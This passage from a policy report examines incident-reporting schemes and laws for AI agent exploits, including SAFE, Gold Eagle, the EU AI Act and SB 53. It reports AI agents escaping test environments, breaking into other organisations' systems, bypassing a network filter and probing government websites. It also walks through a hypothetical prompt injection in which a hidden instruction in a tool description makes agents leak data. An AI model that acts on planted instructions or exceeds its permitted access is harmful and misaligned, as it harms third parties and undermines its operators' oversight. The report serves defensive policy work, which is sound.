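Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Companies do not publicise cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to get past it, though others running similar systems could learn from the agent's behaviour. A near miss can also give warning before a fast exploit starts to spread.

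Near misses may be very common, which makes the threshold for reporting them hard to set. The alliance had more than 120 members when the draft appeared, so if each filed one report per working day, SAFE would receive more than 600 a week. Somebody would have to read them all and notice if, say, six members had described the same exploit in different words. If the threshold is too low, those six reports could be lost among hundreds of routine ones, but if it is too high, members may never file them.

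### The evidence SAFE would preserve

After an incident, members would keep prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. He compared an aircraft's flight recorder to the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and can monitor everything the agent does.

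But an agent with wide permissions on its own machine may be able to change the harness's files, whereas a flight crew can't alter a real flight recorder. Members would therefore still need copies that the agent can't reach.

The evidence Axios lists covers much of what Pustozerova and colleagues recommend for a security report, but it does not expressly include the agent's memory or the chain of delegation between agents. If a warning about the Larkfield exploit had lacked a record of the agent's memory, the malicious contact would have stayed in place. The draft is open for comment, so the alliance could easily add both.

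### SAFE's deadlines

According to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, members would have to meet these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations | Those organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure | Those customers |
| Four business days | Files a first confidential report | SAFE |
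| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | Anyone |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs | Probably SAFE, and possibly others |

The deadlines would speed up disclosure. A member that discovered its incident promptly and published within 30 days would disclose much sooner than the 70-day median in Manifold's cases. However, the 30-day report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, and a cautious company could cite any of them to delay.

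Four business days is also a long time for an exploit that copies itself. A member that discovers an incident on a Thursday has until the following Wednesday to file its first report. If the number of compromised agents doubled every six hours, it would have time to double 24 times in those six days, enough to reach nearly every vulnerable agent in a population of 100,000. A member could report sooner, and the duty to notify affected organisations applies before the deadline.

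Whether SAFE would warn operators in time therefore depends largely on who counts as affected. The term could cover only organisations whose systems or data the incident has already harmed, or it could also include anyone running the vulnerable product. Accounts of the draft mostly suggest the narrower meaning. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a process in which the alliance receives reports, analyses them and then notifies the parties. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance similarly promises to inform affected parties promptly and then provide shared controls based on recurring failures.

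None of these accounts describes a separate early alert for operators that are exposed but unharmed. These operators would probably first hear about the exploit from the preliminary public report, up to 30 days later, or from SAFE's recommendations, which might take longer to write. Detection rules and machine-readable policies would make good alerts if SAFE released them quickly, because software can apply them without waiting for a person to read them. The announcement says only that SAFE could publish them where appropriate.

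SAFE could alert its members earlier and still keep the full report confidential. The sample alert about Larkfield did not name the operator that reported the leak. SAFE could send a similar alert to all its members under TLP:GREEN as soon as a second party had reproduced the exploit. If the exploit was already in use, SAFE could send an alert marked "unconfirmed" even sooner.

### Review and governance

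SAFE's reviews would cover the whole system around an incident, including its models, safeguards, tools, runtime environment, monitoring, human operations and supply chain. In the Larkfield case, reviewers would ask why the hidden instruction worked on one model but failed on another in testing, and why no safeguard caught it. On the tool and runtime environment, they would ask why the agent loaded an untrusted description and why it could share a calendar without approval. Monitoring failed too, since the firm learned of the problem only when somebody noticed an unfamiliar contact. Because the thief used stolen credentials, reviewers would also examine Larkfield's staff procedures and the supply chain that delivered the bad release.

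A review like this can identify several places to stop the next exploit, which is useful when developers cannot make the model fully resistant. However, reviews take time, and SAFE can recognise a recurring failure only after receiving more than one report. This work could make agents harder to compromise over months or years, but operators would still need a much faster warning process.

The draft proposes independent governance with representatives from across the AI industry, so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. The same rules would apply to open and proprietary AI systems. These provisions matter because the drafters include companies that sell security products and AI infrastructure. A recommended control could favour one of their products, and a report could embarrass a competitor.

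Nvidia also has a political interest in the alliance. In Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance, saying hundreds and hundreds of companies being vetted* (2026), Mark Weatherford, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, says Nvidia wants to get ahead of debates in Washington about regulating open and closed models. This interest is a reason to check whether the final rules limit the drafters' influence, though the reporting scheme may still be useful.

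### The developers outside the alliance

OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when the draft appeared. Models from both companies had recently escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, in the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute described sustained and potentially harmful activity by both companies' models against real people and organisations.

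On 9 October 2026, Tech.eu reported that the alliance's website still did not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. When asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said the Linux Foundation had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies waiting for approval, but did not say whether OpenAI was one of them. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter in support of open-source AI that led to the alliance, so they did not oppose all of its aims.

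Without OpenAI, SAFE would have had to learn about the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Hugging Face, a member, could have reported what it saw on its own systems, but OpenAI held the agents' prompts and the records of what the agents did before reaching Hugging Face. An outside victim may not know that its attacker was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, but it would presumably need another Forum member's permission to pass that member's confidential reports to SAFE. A formal arrangement between the two bodies would be more dependable than relying on a shared member.

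SAFE was not yet in operation in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance still presented it as a request for comments. Even if the alliance adopts it, membership is voluntary and SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that report.

### Gold Eagle and flaws found by AI

The US government has a new reporting system linked to AI, but it handles a different problem from agent incidents. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The Treasury and CISA manage the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, with the Department of War, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

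Advanced AI models can find software vulnerabilities much faster than people can process the reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how Gold Eagle takes in these reports, checks that the vulnerabilities are real and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA uses to work with suppliers. Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, prioritise repairs and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily and keep their existing arrangements for handling vulnerabilities.

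In this system, AI finds the flaw, which may be in a database or an office printer that has no AI in it. In an agent exploit, the attacker manipulates the agent. The attack on Hugging Face involved both. The Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's agents found are the kind Gold Eagle handles. Other operators would not learn from the fixes why the agents tried to leave or how about 1,200 of them came to communicate with each other, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately.

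The two kinds of report also need different handling. Krell told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. That is true of many behavioural failures but not of all agent exploits, since EchoLeak got a CVE number and Google repaired its database tool. Gold Eagle could probably take a report of a coding error in an agent's tools, especially if an AI system had found the error. Gold Eagle would be poorly suited to a report of a hidden instruction that works in 30% of runs and can be fixed only by changing permissions.

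Still, an agent incident exchange would, like Gold Eagle, have to process large numbers of reports, recognise duplicates and send verified information to suppliers and operators. CISA could adapt Gold Eagle by accepting success rates in place of a yes-or-no test, and workarounds in place of patches. But as long as the clearinghouse is limited to software flaws, it may not be able to replace an AI-ISAC.

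### The fusion center and the US–China channel

Another proposal, not yet carried out, is for an AI threat fusion center. In the United States, a fusion center is an office where staff from different agencies pool information. States and cities created many of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI fusion center could compare companies' reports with intelligence about foreign attackers, which no company could do alone. But analysts would have to remove secret material before warning most operators, and the exploit could reach those operators before the warning did.

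After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. If one country's agents attacked systems in the other, its government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. Operators would learn of an exploit through it only if their own government passed on a warning. Organisations can also send technical reports across the border without diplomats, as CERT/CC did when it notified the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

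### One exploit and five exposed organisations

The Larkfield exploit shows whom these schemes might miss. Suppose that SAFE and the AI-ISAC are both operating, that the logistics firm belongs to each, and that it confirms the problem on Thursday 4 March. Assume also that the hidden instruction works on the models of the four other organisations that run Larkfield Calendar 4.2.1:

- A US bank belongs to the AI-ISAC and uses a model hosted by a member of the Frontier Model Forum.
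- A design studio belongs to SAFE and uses the same hosted model.
- A travel agency belongs to nothing. It uses a booking agent from a small software company and doesn't know that the agent contains Larkfield's server.
- A hospital in Spain belongs to nothing and runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

A fifth organisation, a law firm, has no agents, but details of its meetings were among the 212 calendar entries that the logistics firm's agent shared.

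Under SAFE's draft rules, the logistics firm would notify the law firm as soon as possible because the leak had exposed the law firm's information. The law firm needs to know about the leak, but it has no agent to protect. The logistics firm would file its confidential report by Wednesday 10 March and publish a preliminary account by 3 April. The design studio, though a member, might hear nothing before then unless SAFE treated it as an affected organisation. The bank, the travel agency and the hospital would not be notified and would have to find the public report themselves.

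The result would be better if Larkfield were also a SAFE member. It would then have 72 hours to notify customers facing a credible data exposure, which could reasonably include everyone running version 4.2.1. The bank and the studio might hear by 7 March. The travel agency would depend on its software supplier to forward the message. If the hospital had downloaded the server without registering, Larkfield would have no contact address for it. When a shared tool carries the exploit, its supplier is a more useful member than any one victim.

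The logistics firm cannot report directly to the Frontier Model Forum, but it can tell the developer of its agent's model. If that developer shared the report, the Forum's members could block the hidden instruction on their hosted models, protecting the bank and the studio. The block would also protect the travel agency if its booking agent used one of those models. But these three might not know to delete "Larkfield Sync" from their agents' memory, where the contact would remain after the block. The block would not cover the hospital's model. The Forum's members might also decide that a calendar leak was too minor to share.

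An AI-ISAC could alert the bank within hours and pass the alert to ISACs in other sectors. The design studio and the travel agency are not critical infrastructure and would probably be outside the system. The Spanish hospital would be outside it too, unless the center published the alert or had an agreement with a Spanish response team.

| Exposed organisation | SAFE | Frontier Model Forum | AI-ISAC |
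|---|---|---|---|
| US bank | Public report after up to 30 days, or earlier notice from Larkfield | Protection through its hosted model, probably no warning | Early alert |
| Design studio | Uncertain despite membership | Protection through its hosted model, probably no warning | Missed |
| Travel agency | Missed unless its supplier forwards a notice | Protection only if its supplier uses a member's model | Missed |
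| Spanish hospital | Missed until the public report | Missed | Missed unless the alert is public or another response team relays it |
| Law firm | Early notice of the data leak | Missed | Missed |

The travel agency and the hospital are the least likely to hear about the exploit in time, and they may also have the fewest staff to investigate. A prompt public advisory could help both, as could a registry that withdrew the bad version. The disclosure centre that Longpre and Appel propose would suit them better than a membership scheme, though someone would still have to find out that the booking agent contained Larkfield's server.

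The AI-ISAC results are the least certain, because nobody has settled its rules. The following table compares all the schemes, with the position in autumn 2026 where later information exists:

| Scheme | Who may take part | What they report | How fast | Who sees it | Operating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can report; MITRE considers contributing organisations for membership | Attacks on AI systems in use and accidents involving them | No deadline | Members, with identifying details removed | Accepting reports in summer 2025 |
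| CISA playbook | Companies and agencies working with CISA | AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities | No deadline | CISA and whomever the sender allows; the public if CISA issues an advisory | Published in January 2025, but CISA was absent from the White House AI task force in November 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No announced deadline | Members | In force since March 2025, with little public evidence of use |
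| AI-ISAC | Not settled, but intended for critical infrastructure | AI security threats | Not settled | Probably members | No; under discussion in February 2026 |
| SAFE | Developers, operators, cloud and tool providers and researchers, with governments as observers | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing and certain near misses | From immediate notice to 90 days | Affected organisations and SAFE first, then possibly the public | No; draft open for comment in September 2026 |
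| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, software suppliers and agencies | Software flaws found by AI | No fixed deadline for reporting | The agencies that run it, then suppliers and operators | Yes, but not for agent exploits in general |
| AI threat fusion center | Not settled | Probably company reports and government intelligence | Not settled | Probably agencies first | No |
| US–China channel | The two governments | AI incidents of concern to either government | Not settled | The two governments | Announced in September 2026 |

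## What the law requires companies to report, and who sees it

Unlike the voluntary schemes, laws can make a company report an agent exploit, and more of them now do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identified only China and the European Union as having reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California's mandate took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due in January 2027. An EU law on software security has also required reports since September 2026. Most of these laws cover only serious harm and send the reports to a government office. The software security law also makes companies warn their users.

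### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires them to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. The definition beside the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* covers any incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

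The developer has 15 days to report the incident, counted from when the developer or the operator becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. The article does not require anyone to warn other operators of the same system.

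Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Article 73 is in a different chapter and is not among the postponed rules listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, but a developer could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until the definition applies. The same postponement covers operators' duties to tell the developer about a serious incident and to keep logs for six months.

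According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, a company that develops both the model and the system built on it will generally report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. If an exploit hit agents in a dozen countries, the AI Office would have a good overview, but the article doesn't require it to inform the authorities in the other eleven. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes a further exception for sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. Those sectors would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

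Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a duty to report. Article 55 of the Act, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, tells them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, turns this into deadlines:

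- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories to the code must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in the news, research papers and databases, and give users and downstream developers a way to report them. The code therefore helps information get from operators to the developer and then to the AI Office, but its commitment on serious incidents does not require the developer or the AI Office to warn operators.

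### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Its main requirements start in December 2027, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for a vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

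Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces the legal text, which requires each report to go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which does the work of a CERT, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration is not enough, so Måløy's unreleased worm for Word documents would not have triggered the duty to report.

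Manufacturers must also tell affected users what happened and how to protect themselves. Citadelo's *CRA vulnerability reporting* notes that discussions of the law often overlook this requirement. Where appropriate, the notices should be machine-readable, so operators' software could act on them automatically. If a manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT can inform users itself.

The CSIRT that receives a report also shares it with its counterparts in other EU countries, though it can delay this on security grounds. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* explains the concern that the reporting platform will hold details of unfixed flaws that attackers want.

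The law has several gaps for agents. It mostly exempts free software that volunteers publish without a commercial purpose, including many agent tools. It may also not cover an online service that is not part of a product. It is also unclear when an agent's tendency to follow planted text counts as a vulnerability. The definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, but if every successful attack of this kind counted, the maker of a popular email agent might have to report almost continuously.

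### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. The reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. CalMatters (2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

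SB 53 requires developers to report only a few kinds of incident. Under the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, they must report tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, the developer must report it if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An exploit that leaked the files of thousands of companies could meet none of these conditions. The Office of Emergency Services will report to the Legislature once a year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*,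 so an operator might learn about an incident a year late.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Wei and Heim describe the 2025 bill as limited to safety incidents, so a leak of customer data alone would probably not qualify.

The federal rule on critical infrastructure would come closer to warning other operators, but it is overdue. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, companies in critical sectors would have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law also tells CISA to pass anonymised warnings and indicators to other organisations, including ISACs. Companies don't have to report until CISA's final rule takes effect.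 The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 4 September 2026) still described the rule as taking shape.

The White House task force discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents when it met on 12 November 2026, according to a spokesperson's statement reported by CNA. CNA does not say which incidents developers would report, by when, or to whom. Task force members also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

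| Duty and status in late 2026 | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | What other operators receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: applies formally, but the definition of high-risk does not apply until December 2027 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code: in force | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing required |
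| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14: in force | Manufacturers | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours | National CSIRT and ENISA | A notice, if they use the affected product |
| SB 53: in force | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if urgent | Possibly an annual summary |
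| RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | State office | Nothing required |
| CIRCIA: final rule pending in September 2026 | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | Anonymised warnings from CISA |

### One injection and 300 operators

Suppose a Dutch company sells a document-search tool through a registry run by another firm. An attacker steals the company's credentials and adds a hidden instruction to the tool's description. Agents at 300 operators, 120 in the EU and 180 in the United States, load the tool and send customers' names and addresses to an outside server. Nobody is physically harmed. To keep the dates simple, assume everyone involved finds out at 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026.

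The first deadlines would come from general laws on security and data protection, not from AI laws. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, each EU operator would have 72 hours to report the leak to a data protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Operators in critical sectors might also have to warn a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the EU was still negotiating changes to both laws in August 2026.

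| Law | Who reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The tool company | Early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday 8 December, fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday 10 December |
| NIS2 | EU operators in critical sectors, if the incident is significant | Early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday 8 December |
| GDPR | Up to 120 EU operators | By 9:00 on Thursday 10 December |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The model's developer, if the leak counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | By Saturday 12 December |
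| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably nobody until December 2027 | No deadline |
| SB 53 | Nobody, because there was no injury, catastrophic risk or deception of the developer | No deadline |
| RAISE Act | Nobody, because it is not yet in force | No deadline |
| CIRCIA | US critical infrastructure companies, but only if a final rule has taken effect | By 9:00 on Thursday 10 December |

Many of the 180 US operators might have no duty to report to anyone. State data breach laws typically require a report only if a breach exposes something more sensitive than a name and address, such as a Social Security number.

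The authorities could receive more than 100 reports and still not realize that they all concern the same exploit. Data protection authorities mainly need to know whose data leaked, and the reports would be spread across many countries. The CSIRT and ENISA would receive the most useful report, because it would come from the company whose tool carried the instruction.

Only the tool company's notice to its users could warn all 300 operators directly, and only if the company could reach them. The registry may know who downloaded the tool, but it might have no reporting duty under any of these laws. The tampered Cline release reached about 500 machines an hour. At that rate, a tool still available at the 24-hour deadline would have reached another 12,000 machines.

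The result would be worse if the attacker had created the tool, because there would be no honest manufacturer to report it. The companies that made the agents might then have to report, but only if their agents' tendency to follow instructions in a tool description counted as a vulnerability. A single death or serious injury could trigger more of the AI laws than another 3,000 compromised operators would.

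### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, healthcare and nuclear power. They identify seven design choices: the system's goal, who reports to whom, what type of incident counts, how close it must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens to the report. Their study excludes security incidents, in which an outsider compromises an AI system, but it still applies to much of the problem covered in this report. They caution that sharing details of a security flaw carries risks, although sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning.

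A reporting system's goal affects most of the other choices in its design. A system for learning needs many candid reports, including reports of near misses, and people file these more readily with a body that cannot punish them. Accountability instead requires a regulator that can demand reports and impose penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, since the threat of a fine discourages candour. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) nevertheless assigns both goals to Article 73, describing it as an early warning system for authorities and a way to hold developers responsible.

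Confidentiality can encourage reporting. NASA has run aviation's main confidential reporting system since 1975, although the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the industry. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports. But when NASA began running a similar system for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete intensely, incidents cross many industries and there are almost no unions to help run a system.

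When a report is confidential rather than anonymous, the CERT knows who sent it and can ask them for logs. A public report can reach every operator, but a company will probably write less if it expects customers and lawyers to read it.

The choice of recipient also affects how many reports a system receives. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If operators behave similarly, the model's developer may not learn of an exploit until the report has passed through several companies, and the developer's legal deadline may not start until then. One remedy is a single contact point, such as the US National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each one to the right agency.

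### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that companies often stay silent without it. CNA reports that OpenAI and other developers disclosed several agent breakouts weeks or months afterwards, some only after independent researchers had discovered them. Mandates have produced reports in other industries. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' compulsory reports make up 90% of the main US database on problems with medical products. They also cite a study by Kesari that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. A regulator that receives reports from every operator can also recognise patterns that no single operator could see.

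The same research shows how companies evade reporting mandates. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about breaches were 13.1% lower in states that closed the loophole. When US rules on car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers to questions. An AI developer could similarly argue that a leak through a planted instruction was the tool supplier's responsibility, or that it was not quite serious enough to report.

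Mandates also tend to leave out near misses, because they usually apply only after severe harm. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents had caused major harm, while 82% had caused none. If agent incidents followed a similar pattern, a law limited to major harm would capture fewer than 1% of them. The reports it did require might also arrive too late to help. An exploit that doubles once a day would multiply by more than 32,000 in fifteen days.

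These problems mostly come from what triggers the mandates and where the reports go, so a better law could avoid some of them. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, in which a company sends a short notice first and the results of its investigation later. For a spreading exploit, the first notice could be as short as the Larkfield alert and go to a CERT with a duty to warn other operators, while the regulator could receive the full account later. Separating the two reports would make the first less risky to send, though a company might still worry that admitting the problem would invite an investigation. Near misses would probably still be reported only voluntarily.

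## Why companies stay silent and what could change that

When agent incidents become public, the news usually comes late and lacks details that other operators need. The best evidence is Manifold's ledger of 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026, in which the median delay was 70 days. According to IT Brew, companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of these cases (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). Without the cause or the version, another operator can't tell whether its own agents have the same weakness.

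Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about hidden incidents. Its ledger includes only publicly reported incidents, so it leaves out those that companies have kept secret and those from mid-2026 that they may disclose in 2027. The true delay is therefore probably longer than 70 days. A company that gives no root cause may be concealing it, or may not know why its agent acted as it did.

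### Late discovery and late disclosure

The 70 days combine the time a company takes to notice an incident with the time it takes to tell anyone. Both were significant in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, without needing to know who the attacker was. OpenAI had the agents' records, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It published the report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

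Anthropic's test breaches seem to have taken longer to become public. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. If the earliest breach happened in April, it went undisclosed for at least three months. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

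OpenAI disclosed a later case much faster. The Press Trust of India reported that one of its agents got past a network filter during training on 20 September, and OpenAI had disclosed this by 25 September. But that same week, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

In all these cases, agents exceeded their limits during tests or training, and no exploit passed from one company's agents to another's. The cases are still relevant because each company had to decide whether to share something embarrassing about its agents that others running similar systems would want to know. They also show that legal protection for reporting can solve only part of the problem, because OpenAI could not have reported on 13 July what it learned on 20 July. An exploit that doubled daily would have grown 128-fold in that week.

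### Who pays for a warning and who benefits

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn used a mathematical model to show that firms that share security information can each reach a given level of security for less money. But each firm would do even better by using the others' information and withholding its own. Without some incentive to share, the firms stop sharing and spend too little on security.

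Suppose 50 operators run the same agent and one discovers an exploit after an attack. Reporting it would cost that operator $300,000 in legal fees, staff time and lost customers. A warning would save each of the other 49 operators $20,000, or $980,000 in all. The group would gain $680,000 overall, but the operator that was attacked stays silent because it would bear the whole cost of reporting and get none of the savings.

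The same 50 operators would gladly have promised to share reports before they knew which of them would be attacked first. Each would have had a 1 in 50 chance of paying $300,000 and a 49 in 50 chance of saving $20,000, an average gain of $13,600 per incident. But after an attack, the victim can save $300,000 by breaking the promise, and the others may never find out.

At this price, reporting an exploit would cost more than it saved if fewer than 15 other operators were exposed. Making reports cheaper would persuade reluctant companies to send the most important warnings, and would also make it worthwhile to report exploits that expose fewer operators.

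*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, models firms that compete for customers. In this model, sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are more alike, even though that makes them closer rivals. Larger firms also gain more from sharing. In the 2003 model, firms spend less on security when they share information, whereas in the 2005 model sharing and spending reinforce each other. Both results are theoretical, and neither paper covers AI agents.

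### Lawsuits and regulators

A written report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Customers whose data leaked might ask a court for the report, which might show that the company had known about an unsafe setting for weeks. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to advise saying little until the facts are settled, and by then the exploit may have spread.

A CERT can promise confidentiality, but a court may be able to override that promise if no law backs it. A safe harbour, a legal or contractual promise not to punish people for reporting in good faith, is stronger. The main US example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing indicators and defensive measures if they follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. It also exempts indicators given to the federal government from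 freedom of information requests and limits how regulators can use them. According to CNA, the law also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. An operator may need this protection if it scans customers' messages to its agents.

The name of a malicious package or the text of a planted instruction would probably count as an indicator under the 2015 law, because it describes how an attack works. A report that an agent broke into another company without any attacker's help fits the law less well.

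A safe harbour could protect a careless company from the people it harmed. A law can reduce this problem by protecting the report without excusing the conduct. Victims could still sue over the leak and ask for the original logs, but they couldn't use the report as an admission of fault. Reporting would still carry some legal risk for the company, because the report might alert people who had not known they could sue.

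Reporting to a CERT instead of a regulator removes the fear of a fine, but could leave the regulator unaware that a company keeps making the same mistake. A compromise would be to reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and let regulators act on whatever they discover for themselves.

### Reputation and customer contracts

Removing a company's name from an alert protects its reputation, unless readers can guess who it is. This works better for operators than for suppliers. The alert about Larkfield could leave out the logistics firm's name, but it had to name Larkfield Calendar so that readers would know what to remove. Since the supplier of a compromised tool can't stay anonymous, the best it can do for its reputation is respond quickly. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the choice about disclosure is a balance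 between being responsible and having "your ducks in a row".

Customer contracts can also keep a company silent. A firm that manages calendars for a bank may have promised to keep everything about the bank's systems confidential, and an agent's logs could reveal a lot about them. If the firm has 200 such customers, it can't ask each one for permission during an attack. It could instead add a clause to its contracts in advance that allows it to give a CERT the technical details of an attack without the customer's name or data. Large customers might refuse the clause, and older contracts would lack it until renewal.

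### Competitors and antitrust law

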